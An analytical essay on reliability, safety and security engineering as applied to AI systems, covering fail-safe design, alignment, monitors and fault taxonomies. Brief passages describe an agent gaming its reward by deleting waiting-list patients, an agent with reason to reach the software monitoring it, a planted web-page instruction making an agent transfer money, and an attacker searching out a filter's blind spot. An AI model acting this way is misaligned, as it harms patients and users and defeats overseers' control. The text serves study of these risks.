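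One can object that this program is not reliable, because its function is to give patients the right dose and every overdose is a failure to do so. It is reliable only in the narrower sense that it conforms to its specification. Testers measure reliability in this narrower sense when they take their expected results from the specification.

Some systems are reliable and unsafe even by the stricter standard. The railway signalling computer that shows a false green light once a year has about a 99.9 per cent chance of running for ten hours without failing. Most office software fails more often, but each false green light can kill everyone on a train.

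### Fail-safe design

Since no system avoids failure completely, designers try to control which failures occur. Avižienis and colleagues call a system *fail-safe* if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. The designer looks for a state in which the system can do little harm, and designs the system so that faults put it in that state. For example, a railway signal can be built to show green only while it receives a continuous message that the track is clear. If a cable breaks, the message stops and the signal turns red.

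Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as being in one of four states: working normally, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. If fault tolerance does not correct an error, the design should make the system fail safely. For example, a train with a defect stops, and staff take it out of service. After an unsafe failure, such as a crash, the railway can still recover and revise its signalling, but people may have died.

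Fail-safe design requires a harmless state that the system can reach when something goes wrong. A train can usually stop on the track, although it should not stop in a tunnel if it is on fire. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Its safety depends on continued correct service, so engineers cannot make it safer in flight by giving up reliability. Stopping may also be harmful for an AI agent, which may leave two databases incomplete if it stops halfway through moving customer records from one to the other.

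Something also has to detect the problem. Avižienis and colleagues write that a detector can fail by raising a false alarm or by giving no signal when service has failed. The train that halts at every doubt has false alarms, and it is safe only if doubt arises in every dangerous situation. If the perception model in the earlier example classified the pedestrian as background with high confidence, a rule to brake when in doubt would not help.

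### Accidents in which every component works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that even perfect components would not make a system safe. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) treats system safety and reliability engineering as separate approaches, each suited to different industries and systems. In a paper on software in transport, she explains that reliability engineers concentrate on accidents that begin with a component failure, while system safety covers a broader class of accidents. The trade magazine *Control* quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed".

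Suppose a train has a sensor that measures how fast the wheels turn, and a door controller that unlocks the doors when the sensor reads zero. The driver brakes on an icy track, and the wheels lock while the train is still sliding towards the platform. The sensor reads zero, the controller unlocks the doors, and a passenger falls out. Both components met their specifications, so a more accurate sensor or a second copy of the controller would not have prevented the accident.

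Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. *System safety* (2018), an essay on her work, quotes her view that engineers should enforce "behavioral safety constraints" as well as prevent failures. The design in the example does not enforce the constraint that the doors stay locked while the train is moving, because the controller has information about the wheels but none about the train's speed over the ground. Engineers can find this flaw before any accident by starting from the constraint and asking how each command could violate it. They are likely to miss it if they start from a list of parts and their failure rates.

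Although no component failed, the train as a whole did fail in the 2004 taxonomy's terms, because nobody intended its doors to open while it was moving. The cause was a fault in its design. Bloomfield and Rushby call such events *system failures*, as opposed to component failures. So Leveson and the taxonomy describe the same accident in different words. Her substantive claim is that showing each part meets its requirements does little to show that the whole is safe, because the requirements themselves may allow a dangerous combination.

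Bloomfield and Rushby count many well-known disasters as system failures, or as component faults that grew into one, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the crash of Air France flight 447 and the wrongful convictions in the British Horizon scandal. They say that analysts often overlook such dangers because they draw the system boundary too narrowly, including the machine and its operators but not the institutions around them. As an example of a wider analysis, they cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a method of Leveson's to the use of machine learning in monitoring drug prescriptions and in recognising faces in criminal justice. In both cases the researchers found hazards that nobody had identified before.

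If safety depends on the setting, a certificate for one setting does not apply to another. Khlaaf points out that an automated driving system may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in a storm. She proposes that developers of any AI system define its *operational design domain* (the conditions in which it is meant to work) and assess the risks within it. A general-purpose model would therefore need a separate assessment for each intended use. Similarly, aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

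Component reliability still matters under Leveson's argument. Bloomfield and Rushby accept her point about interactions but focus on the failures of AI components, because these components are currently unreliable enough to cause many accidents on their own.

### Is an aligned system a safe one?

Many AI researchers associate safety with *alignment*, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Khlaaf objects that this confuses *system requirements*, which describe what a system should do to satisfy its stakeholders, with *safety requirements*, which limit the harm it may do, even while satisfying them perfectly. Engineers keep the two separate. Khlaaf classes alignment as a kind of system requirement because it concerns what people want from a system. Showing that a system does what people intended therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

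Her example comes from automated driving. The system requirement is that the vehicle moves into the right lane for its next turn. The associated safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car braking at this rate from 50 kilometres an hour takes about seven seconds to stop. The system requirement concerns the passenger who wants to turn, while the safety requirement protects someone in the next lane who never chose to use the system.

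The objection is convincing when alignment means obedience to a particular person or organisation. Suppose hospital managers want to free beds quickly, and an AI agent discharges patients as early as the managers' policy allows. Some of the patients become seriously ill at home. The agent did exactly what the managers intended, and the harm came from those intentions.

Defenders of alignment can reply that they mean human values in general, which include the interests of patients. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and argues that even if developers specify values that rule out harm, a complex system that meets a well-intentioned specification will still cause harm that nobody foresaw. The specification of the train doors, for instance, was well intentioned. Stating good values does not identify the hazards or estimate the risks, so someone still has to do both.

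A stronger reply starts from her own definition of a hazard. If a hazard is any condition that can lead to harm, then a goal that nobody intended is a hazard when a capable system pursues it. Suppose the hospital's agent learned in training that it earns a reward whenever the waiting list gets shorter, and it now deletes the names of patients who have not answered a message. The danger comes from the gap between the agent's goal and the managers' intention, and closing that gap would remove the hazard.

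*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes two versions of this concern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early research group in the field, warns that a system whose objectives do not fully capture ours may acquire incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes people losing control of agents that are far more intelligent than they are and whose goals conflict with theirs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that some of the technical research on such problems already amounts to identifying and analysing hazards, including rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour and goals that fit the training examples but produce unintended behaviour in new situations.

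How much this reply matters depends on the system. A dosing program can cause harm only by giving a wrong dose, so engineers can list the harmful outputs without asking about goals. An agent that can write programs, send messages and spend money has many more ways to pursue an unintended goal, and nobody can list them all in advance. The model may also carry the same goal into every application, so separate assessments of each intended use could miss it.

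The reply therefore refutes Khlaaf's claim that alignment should not count as part of safety, but not her claim that alignment is insufficient. The agent that discharges patients too early would pass any test of whether it follows the managers' intentions, and only an analysis of what happens to the patients would reveal the problem.

### What "AI safety" means as the name of a field

Part of the disagreement arises because "AI safety" is also the name of a research field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who are philosophers, compare three accounts of what belongs to it:

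- On the *Safety Conception*, a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- On the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- On the *Engineering Conception*, the field is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs if it applies that discipline's methods to AI.

They defend the Safety Conception. They say many researchers would endorse it if asked but often act on one of the others, for example by treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. They ask which concept would be best to have, rather than what the term already means. They judge each concept by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

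On the first test, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception separates problems with a common cause. The text in a language model's training data leads it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs. The Engineering Conception leaves out proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. The Safety Conception includes all of these but still excludes some work, such as research on whether an institution has a legitimate claim to use AI, because that research is not mainly about preventing harm.

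Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument on the second test is weaker. They imagine a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than a community that first excludes some projects. This is almost true by definition if the community can rank the projects correctly. Real funders cannot compare the expected benefit of a project on bias with that of a project on power-seeking agents, and may neglect whichever is harder to assess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophic risks would receive less attention by saying that work on these risks would keep its priority if it deserved it, but this also assumes that the community can rank projects correctly.

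The Safety Conception defines a field by its aims, whereas Habli defines a condition that the use of an AI system either meets or does not. A company can employ hundreds of people to research ways of reducing harm and still sell an unsafe product, so the size of its safety programme is not evidence about the risk to any user.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) distinguish two strategies for building a safe system with an AI component. One is to make the AI itself safe, and the other is to design the surrounding system to stay safe even when the AI misbehaves. They recommend starting with the second, because it is hard to demonstrate that a neural network is safe, and restrictions that make this easier also tend to make the network less capable.

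One proposed design adds AI to an industrial plant that already has ordinary control software and an independent emergency shutdown system. The AI controls the plant while a monitor watches the plant's state. If the state approaches its limits, the monitor returns control to the old software. If that is not enough, the shutdown system acts. The AI's mistakes therefore cause interruptions rather than accidents, which makes them a problem of reliability, and reliability usually requires much less rigorous evidence than safety. The AI can keep learning during operation because the safety argument does not depend on how it behaves.

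Without an independent shutdown system, the monitor and the old software have to ensure safety between them. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers must then justify three claims:

1. The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old software can keep the plant safe from that point on.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old software to fail.

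The first claim depends on how quickly the plant can change. A chemical process that heats up over several minutes leaves more time to respond than a car at a crossing.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, make this preference a general policy. They consider aligning opaque models intractable and urge engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". Their alternative is several layers of the external checks they recommended in 2024, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

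The case for working on the AI itself is strongest where conventional safeguards do not work. Winther and Fredriksen consider only physical systems and exclude interaction between people and AI, but even within that scope they accept that a self-driving car may have no realistic alternative to AI. For systems built around a language model, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the external check will probably involve more AI, because it is hard to specify exactly what counts as a correct answer. They also concede that harm may come from a system's capabilities rather than its failures. A model that correctly answers a question about making a biological weapon has not malfunctioned, so a check for incorrect answers would not block the response.

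In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby described a spectrum between the two strategies and saw merit in both. That position is easier to defend than the later slogan, because the strategies can support each other. Training that makes dangerous behaviour rarer reduces how often the safeguards are needed, and safeguards limit the damage when training fails. The choice of emphasis also depends on how soon one expects artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby thought it was still a long way off. Researchers who expect it sooner have more reason to work on the models' goals.

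For a capable agent, the third of Winther and Fredriksen's claims becomes the hardest to justify. Engineers routinely show that a plant's controller cannot interfere with its shutdown system, for example by wiring the two separately. An agent with broad access to a company's computers may be able to reach the software that monitors it, and an unintended goal could give it a reason to do so. The argument for safe use must then include either evidence about the agent's goals or a barrier that works regardless of those goals.

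## What separates security from safety?

An intruder who can switch off a plant's emergency shutdown system can make the plant unsafe, so a claim that a plant is safe often depends on a claim that it is secure. The two claims still need different evidence. Nobody disputes that worn-out brakes are a safety problem and a stolen customer list is a security problem. For less simple cases, writers have distinguished safety from security in at least three ways, which classify many problems with AI systems differently.

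### Security as a composite

Avižienis and colleagues treat security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of which can fail separately. In a hospital's database, a nurse who looks up a celebrity's record out of curiosity breaches confidentiality. A clerk who changes a patient's blood group without permission breaches integrity, and an attacker who floods the database with junk requests until doctors cannot open any records breaches availability. A secure system needs all three. If the hospital encrypted every record and then lost the key, the records would be confidential but no one could read them.

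Their unified definition of security, "the absence of unauthorized access to, or handling of, system state", covers all three breaches. A system's state includes its stored information, computations, communications, connections and physical condition. For a chatbot, that would include the model's parameters, the operator's instructions and the text of users' conversations. Reading these without permission is unauthorised access, while altering them without permission or preventing authorised people from using them is unauthorised handling.

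Avižienis and colleagues define other security terms using the same attributes. *Authenticity* is the integrity of a message's content and origin. *Accountability* is the availability and integrity of the identity of whoever performed an operation. For example, if an AI agent issues refunds through an account that several employees share, the log shows only the account's name. The company then lacks accountability for the refunds, even if nobody has tampered with the log.

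An action can be unauthorised only if there are rules about who may do what. A *security policy* is a set of such rules, and Avižienis and colleagues treat it as part of the system's specification. Like any specification, it can be wrong. Suppose a company bars its staff from opening salary files but forgets to bar them from asking the office chatbot to summarise those files. An employee who asks for a summary breaks no rule, so the security failure lies in the policy.

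Authorisation is also different from intent. A nurse who opens the wrong patient's record by mistake gains unauthorised access but means no harm. A manager with permission to approve payments who approves one to a friend's fake company acts maliciously, but the payment is authorised unless the policy forbids it.

### By intent, by direction or by kind of loss

Many writers use "security" for protection against deliberate harm and "safety" for protection against harm from any other cause. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, contrasts resistance to cybercrime with the ability to avoid catastrophic behaviour after hardware failures, environmental disturbances or mistakes by designers and operators. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose the same distinction for AI. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful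 outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

Safety and security also differ in the direction of the harm. Safety is about the harm a system might do to its environment, and security is about the harm the environment might do to the system. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), credits Bloomfield and Rushby with this summary of how engineers of critical systems have traditionally used the words. Zhao finds it revealing but does not regard it as a complete definition.

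Burns, McDermid and Dobson (1992), quoted in Gleirscher and Kugele's *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), distinguish safety from security by the harm a service could cause. A service is *safety-critical* if its behaviour could be enough to cause "absolute harm" to resources that the organisation operating it is responsible for. It is *security-critical* if it could cause "relative harm" but never absolute harm. Gleirscher and Kugele interpret this as a difference in the degree of harm, but the words also suggest a difference in kind. A broken leg is a loss whatever happens to anyone else, whereas a leaked price list hurts a company because its competitors gain an advantage.

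These definitions classify a service by what it could do, regardless of whether an attacker or a worn part causes the harm. They also prevent any service from belonging to both classes. A pacemaker that a hacker could stop by radio is safety-critical, so it cannot also be security-critical, which would surprise most people who work on medical device security.

Engineers used "safety" and "security" inconsistently well before anyone applied the terms to chatbots. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compares the definitions used in power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and finds inconsistencies and overlaps. It warns that these ambiguities can waste time and leave some risks uncovered when several professions work on one system. *Safety Versus Security* (Clements and StJohn-Green) adds that the nuclear industry's "safety-first" culture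 can obscure the difference between the two terms.

### Four AI cases

The following cases show how the three lines apply to AI:

- *Poisoned training data:* A saboteur adds photographs to the training set of a car's pedestrian detector, with people under umbrellas labelled as background. The car later hits someone with an umbrella.
- *Adversarial road sign:* Someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit. The car drives into the junction and crashes.
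- *Weapon instructions:* A user who plans to kill people obtains instructions for making a weapon from a chatbot.
- *Unprompted leak:* In reply to a harmless question, a language model includes a stranger's medical details, which were in its training data.

| Case | By intent | By direction | By kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Security: the saboteur acted deliberately | Both: the saboteur corrupts the system, which then harms a pedestrian | Safety: the pedestrian may die |
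| Adversarial road sign | Security: someone set out to deceive the car | Both: the sign misleads the system, which then harms people | Safety: people may die |
| Weapon instructions | Security: the user means to do harm | Safety: the harm falls on people outside the system | Safety: people may die |
| Unprompted leak | Safety: nobody attacked | Safety: the system harms a person outside it | Security, if loss of privacy is a relative harm |

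No case has the same classification under all three criteria. Gleirscher and Kugele offer a principle that helps explain why. Both fields protect an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent. In security, the agent is an attacker and the asset is information or access to a function. In safety, the agent is the system itself, and the assets are people, animals or the environment. The criteria agree when the agent and the asset come from the same field, as when a thief steals a customer list. But in the first three AI cases, a person uses the system to harm other people, which combines security's agent with safety's asset. The leak is the reverse, because the system itself exposes information.

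The poisoning case also shows that classifying a failure by intent depends little on the system itself. In the earlier example of a missed pedestrian, careless annotators had mislabelled people with umbrellas. If a saboteur had supplied the same wrong labels, training could have produced the same parameters and led to the same crash. Investigators would therefore have to examine the people who labelled the photographs to classify the crash by intent.

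Defining security by authorisation covers data poisoning more easily than it covers stickers on a road sign. A saboteur who tampers with a company's training set alters data without permission, and training carries the alteration into the model. The person who puts stickers on the sign never touches the car. The car's camera captures whatever is in front of it, as its designers intended, and the image leads to a wrong internal state. One could call this unauthorised handling of the car's state, but then the same might apply to anyone who deliberately misleads a system through its normal inputs.

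Whether the weapon instructions are a security or a safety problem depends on whose intention counts and what the user attacks, although the danger to future victims is the same. Lin and colleagues define security by attacks on the AI system's data, algorithms or operations. A user who tricks the chatbot into ignoring its safety rules attacks its operations, but one who simply asks and receives an answer does not attack the system. In the second case, the harm fits their definition of safety better because the chatbot's developers did not intend it.

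The unprompted leak is hard to classify even within a single source. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines security as freedom from adversarial failures, but says that retrieving personal information involves no direct safety element, whether or not the means are adversarial. The leak is neither adversarial nor, in this view, a direct matter of safety, so it has no clear category. Under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, it is a security failure, because the disclosure was unauthorised and so breached confidentiality, which is part of security whether or not anyone attacked.

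An assessor can avoid much of this trouble by stating the cause and the harm separately. "Someone altered a sign, and the car injured a passenger" shows who needs protection and what behaviour to guard against. The label "safety" or "security" alone leaves out half of that. If an assessor must choose one criterion, intent is the most useful for deciding what evidence to collect, because a deliberate attacker undermines the statistics engineers use for accidents.

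### Average failure rates under attack

Suppose testers find that a system fails on one in a million randomly chosen inputs. The probability of at least one failure in N independent random tries, with a failure rate of p, is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

An ordinary user might never see a failure, but an attacker needs only one and can keep trying. If each random input has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million inputs have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Someone who sends ten inputs a second would reach a million in about 28 hours.

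An attacker can search for failures more efficiently than random testing does. Imagine that a filter for dangerous requests fails only when 20 yes-or-no features of the request all have particular values. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million, so random testing gives a failure rate of roughly one in a million. Suppose the filter also displays a suspicion score, which falls whenever one more feature takes its dangerous value. The attacker can then change one feature at a time, keep each change that lowers the score, and find the failure in at most 21 requests, one to get a starting score and one for each feature.

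Once the attacker finds a failing input, it may work every time, and other people can copy it. If 1 per cent of all requests then use it, the failure rate in service rises to about 1 per cent, 10,000 times the rate in the tests. This can happen even if the tests were accurate and the filter has not changed, because the requests no longer resemble the random sample used in the tests.

Lin and colleagues illustrate when a small probability of failure is still useful against an attacker. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message gets through about once in 4.3 billion times. But an attacker who replaces the message can calculate a new checksum, so the false message gets through every time. Alice therefore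 needs a *message authentication code*, which is calculated with a secret key that only she and Bob know. A random guess at a 32-bit code also gets through about once in 4.3 billion times, and this figure applies to attackers too, provided they do not have the key and know no better method than guessing.

An average failure rate does not limit how often an attacker can succeed unless there is separate evidence that the attacker cannot do much better than chance. Cryptographers can often provide such evidence for a particular method, but developers of a learned model usually cannot, because they do not know which inputs make the model fail or how easily someone could find them.

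Other measures can make the search harder. If the operator of the filter hides the suspicion score and closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, an attacker who guesses at random has about a 0.01 per cent chance of success per account and would need about 10,000 accounts to reach a 63 per cent chance. This defence depends on detecting suspicious requests and on making new accounts hard to open, so a security claim would need evidence for both.

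*The Notion of Security Risk* argues that the usual definition of risk, as a combination of probability and severity, should not be used for security. Its example is software with a vulnerability that lets it enter a state from which harm inevitably follows. An attacker chooses whether to put the software in that state, so the paper calls the notion of probability "misplaced" in security.

Attacks are deliberate, but people can sometimes estimate how likely they are. Insurers, for example, estimate how often burglars will break into houses. These estimates depend on the attackers as much as on the system, and they can become wrong overnight when someone publishes a new method of attack. A failure rate from random tests does not measure the probability of an attack.

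Zhao lists the evidence each field typically uses. For safety, engineers show that they have covered the hazards, that failure rates are low and that built-in checks detect a large enough share of failures. For security, they show that they have considered the relevant threats, blocked the routes an attacker could take, dealt with known vulnerabilities and confirmed that the protections work. They search for weaknesses by *threat modelling* (working out who might attack and how) and *penetration testing*, in which specialists try to break in. A penetration test that finds nothing shows only that those specialists did not succeed with the time and methods they had.

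Regulators also judge the two kinds of risk differently. Menon and Vidalis note that British safety regulation requires operators to reduce risk to "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". In Gleirscher and Kugele's similar account of tolerable risk, operators can stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. An engineer can use data on past fires to estimate the benefit of a safety measure such as a second smoke detector, but the benefit of a security measure such as a stronger lock depends on whether burglars respond by using the window.

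### When the attributes conflict

Avižienis and colleagues mention that availability can conflict with confidentiality as well as with safety. A hospital that locks an account after three wrong passwords makes it harder for an intruder to guess a doctor's password. But the same rule lets a vandal lock every doctor out by deliberately entering wrong passwords, and it may keep a doctor from seeing a patient's allergy record in an emergency. Many hospitals would accept some loss of confidentiality to avoid such lockouts.

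Safety and security can also conflict. When the power fails, a laboratory's exits should unlock so that people can escape a fire, but they should stay locked to keep out thieves. A door that opens from the inside and stays locked from the outside meets both requirements, but only because the people escaping and the thieves are usually on different sides. Software designers cannot always rely on such a difference.

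Features that engineers add for safety may give attackers a way in. Zhao's examples are remote diagnostic connections, emergency maintenance passwords and the systems that send software updates to cars. Engineers can use these to correct a dangerous fault quickly, but an attacker could also use them to introduce one.

A security breach can also invalidate the calculations behind a safety claim. Menon and Vidalis warn that an attacker may disable a backup system, or break down the separation between safety-related software and other software. Suppose a reactor has two independent shutdown channels, each of which fails on one demand in a thousand. Both should fail together on only one demand in a million. An intruder who secretly disables one channel raises the chance that the reactor fails to shut down to one in a thousand. If an intruder can reach both channels through the same maintenance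 account, the channels were never independent with respect to an attack.

Lin and colleagues describe similar tensions in AI. Publishing how a model works can help researchers find dangerous faults, but it can also help attackers find weaknesses. Training a model on deliberately misleading inputs can make it harder to fool, but may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary ones. They add that fixing one weakness may open another. But some methods improve both safety and security. A pedestrian detector that copes better with unusual images may miss fewer people in the rain and be harder to deceive with stickers.

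### Broad and narrow uses in AI

Lin and colleagues want to divide AI safety from AI security by intent because they think the two fields draw on different methods and expertise. They hope a clear boundary would help funders allocate money and regulators write suitable rules. They attribute much of the present confusion to changes in how the term "AI safety" has been used. From the mid-2000s, it referred mainly to the worry that highly capable future systems might harm humanity through their own flaws. As AI came into wider use, some researchers extended the term to nearly every harm that AI might cause, including harm from people who misuse it.

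Lin and colleagues' main example of the broad usage is the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to them, its 2025 edition counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety, and includes risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The report uses "security" more narrowly, for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. By these definitions, safety includes preventing a chatbot from giving a murderer weapon instructions, while preventing a thief from copying the chatbot's code is a matter of security.

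This broad usage lets someone planning for the harm that a new model might do to the public consider accidents and misuse together, without first deciding on anybody's intentions. But it also means that readers can no longer tell from a statement such as "the model passed its safety tests" whether anyone tried to defeat the model. A company could truthfully say this after testing only ordinary requests, and many readers would wrongly assume that it had tested hostile ones too. The broad usage is one example of the widening that Fearnley and Habli call "concept creep".

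*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches. It defines safety as the overall aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes, especially harm to users, and security as protection against adversarial compromise. A security failure is one possible cause of a safety harm, and a coordination error among agents is another. For example, a user could lose money through a security failure if an attacker hides instructions in a web page that make an agent transfer money to the attacker. The user could also lose money without any security failure if two agents both pay the same bill because neither checked with the other.

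This arrangement suits a company that wants to trace every kind of harm back to its causes. It works less well for harms that do not reach users or the public. If a competitor steals a model's parameters and uses them only to build a cheaper product, security has failed, but few people would call the result unsafe. The framework can include such a loss only because it counts financial and reputational damage as harm, which makes its meaning of "safety" much broader than the one used in engineering.

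The British government's AI institute has used both words in its name. Zhao recounts that the government announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, during the first international AI Safety Summit, to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation, and emphasised national security and criminal misuse as central to its mission.

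Zhao takes the new name as evidence that the two words are not interchangeable in English. It does show that the government thought the choice of word mattered, but it fits only one of the three criteria well. Criminal misuse is a security matter by intent, but a safety matter by direction and often by kind of loss. A test of whether a chatbot helps criminals make weapons would count as safety work in the terms of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and as security work under the institute's new name, so readers of the test's results need a description of what the testers did.

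### Languages with one word for both

Many languages use one word for both ideas, which makes the distinction harder. Spiekermann gives *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese and *säkerhet* in Swedish. Schön complains that French *sécurité* confuses even well-informed readers. French specialists sometimes add a second noun, writing *sécurité-innocuité* (harmlessness) for safety and *sécurité-confidentialité* for security. The second compound is misleading because confidentiality is only one of security's three parts.

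Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A literal translation of "safety-security co-assurance", the practice of coordinating the evidence for both, therefore comes out as "*anquan-anquan* co-assurance". Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, proposes that engineers and computer scientists keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from phrases about guarding people and buildings, for security.

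Existing Chinese alternatives do not solve the problem. The established terms for information security and network security both contain *anquan*, and neither covers the protection of buildings, supply chains or AI models. Zhao rejects *anfang* because it suggests burglar alarms and video cameras, and rejects a word based on secrecy because it would leave out integrity and availability.

A self-driving car illustrates the kind of mistake Zhao fears. Even if its makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, an attacker could get past the check on software updates and install one that changes how the car interprets its surroundings. This security threat would undermine the safety claim. If the review documents describe everything as an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not who could attack the car or how it verifies that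 an update is genuine.

Zhao considers established usage the strongest objection to the proposal. Chinese laws, national standards, textbooks and professional qualifications already use *anquan* for security and are hard to rename. Zhao therefore proposes leaving official titles unchanged and having authors use the new word in their own analysis, with the English term in brackets at first mention. Zhao also argues that established usage is a reason to change, because the longer an ambiguous category stays in databases and review checklists, the more it affects what people record and notice. Another objection is that safety and security are too closely linked to separate. Zhao replies that doctors distinguish causes from symptoms even though those are linked too.

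The proposal would make titles, search terms and checklists clearer with little downside, but it is supported by plausible examples rather than by evidence that the shared word has caused accidents or failed reviews. English already has two words, and its speakers still disagree about where to use them. Zhao distinguishes safety from security partly by intent, contrasting non-adversarial harm with adversarial threats, and partly by the direction of the harm. A car that misreads an altered stop sign is a case of *anbao* if classified by intent, but both words apply if it is classified by direction, so Chinese engineers who adopted the new term would still have to agree on a criterion.

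## Do the fault classes cover learned models and AI agents?

Engineers choose a defence according to the kind of fault they expect. A spare circuit helps when a chip wears out and a lock helps against a burglar, but neither helps when the design is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues classified faults in detail so that a specification can state which classes a system has to withstand. Their classes cover most faults in learned models reasonably well. They work less well when nobody can say exactly what a model is for, or when an agent does harm that no person wanted.

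### Eight viewpoints and 31 classes

The classification describes each fault from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. The table follows the conference slides of Avizienis and colleagues.

| Viewpoint | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Did the fault arise before or after the system entered use? | Development or operational |
| System boundary | Did it arise inside or outside the system? | Internal or external |
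| Cause | Did people play a part in it? | Human-made or natural |
| Dimension | Does it affect equipment or programs and data? | Hardware or software |
| Objective | Did someone want to do harm? | Malicious or nonmalicious |
| Intent | Did the person mean to act as they did? | Deliberate or nondeliberate |
| Capability | Did the person lack the competence for the job? | Incompetence or accidental |
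| Persistence | Does the fault last? | Permanent or transient |

Two values for each of eight viewpoints give 2^8 = 256 combinations, but Avižienis and colleagues consider only 31 of them likely. One reason is that some viewpoints don't apply to some faults. Lightning has no objective, so it makes no sense to ask whether it was malicious, deliberate or incompetent. Intent and capability also don't apply to malicious faults. Cause, objective, intent and capability therefore have six sensible combinations instead of 16: natural, malicious, and four kinds of nonmalicious human-made fault. Combining these six with the 16 combinations of the other four viewpoints gives 96.

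Their chart excludes more classes. Natural faults affect only hardware. Development faults are internal and permanent, because they remain in the finished system until someone removes them. Human-made faults that arise during use come from outside the system. These rules leave 5 natural, 6 malicious and 24 nonmalicious human-made classes. The chart omits four of the nonmalicious ones, leaving 31 classes in total.

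Avižienis and colleagues expected that more combinations might turn up, and learned models may provide one. Suppose a chatbot keeps learning from its conversations with users, and its parameters come to encode the wrong dose for a common drug. This fault is human-made, internal and in software, but it arose during use, and the chart has no class for that combination. One could call the learning maintenance, which Avižienis and colleagues count as development in their 2004 paper. But they also say that maintenance involves an outside agent, such as a repairman, and here nobody decided on the change or checked it.

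### Mistakes, bad decisions and malice

People cause the faults in 26 of the 31 classes. The slides also estimate what share of failures each kind of nonmalicious fault causes. In computers such as servers, about 60 per cent of failures came from development faults. In larger and more tightly controlled systems, such as airliners and the telephone network, 40 to 50 per cent came from people interacting with the system, although closer analysis often traced these to the design. The estimates are about two decades old, but they explain why the taxonomy divides human-made faults into so many classes.

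Human-made faults are divided first by objective. A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to do harm, either during development, by hiding a destructive routine in a program, or during use, by breaking into the system. All others are nonmalicious, and they include failures to act as well as wrong actions.

Avižienis and colleagues divide nonmalicious faults by intent into mistakes and bad decisions. A programmer who types a minus sign instead of a plus makes a mistake, because she did not mean to type it. A manager who removes a slow safety check to speed up the program makes a bad decision, because he meant to remove it but did not realise that this was a fault. Bad decisions in development usually come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

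The last division, new in 2004, separates accidents from incompetence. A qualified electrician may connect the wrong wire by accident, while someone with no training may do so because he doesn't know which wire is which. When a fault has caused financial loss or deaths, Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will have to decide which it was. They also apply the idea to organisations, citing an American project to replace the country's air traffic control system, which failed at a cost of $1.5 billion.

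### Four machine-learning faults

Avižienis and colleagues did not discuss machine learning. This table classifies four common faults using the definitions in their taxonomy, though other readers might classify some of them differently.

| Fault | Closest class | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | Development fault, nonmalicious, a mistake | Almost nowhere |
| Badly chosen training objective | Development fault, nonmalicious, a bad decision | Nobody may have the competence that the job requires |
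| Conditions of use that differ from the training data | Development fault, nonmalicious, an omission | The change may have been impossible to foresee |
| Instruction planted in a web page | Operational fault, external, malicious | Harmless text can have the same effect |

The annotators who labelled people under umbrellas as background made a mistake. If their employer had given the work to people who did not understand the instructions, a board of inquiry might call the fault incompetence. If a saboteur had supplied the labels, the fault would be malicious. The taxonomy also covers labelling by another model, because it includes faults that faulty development tools introduce into the product.

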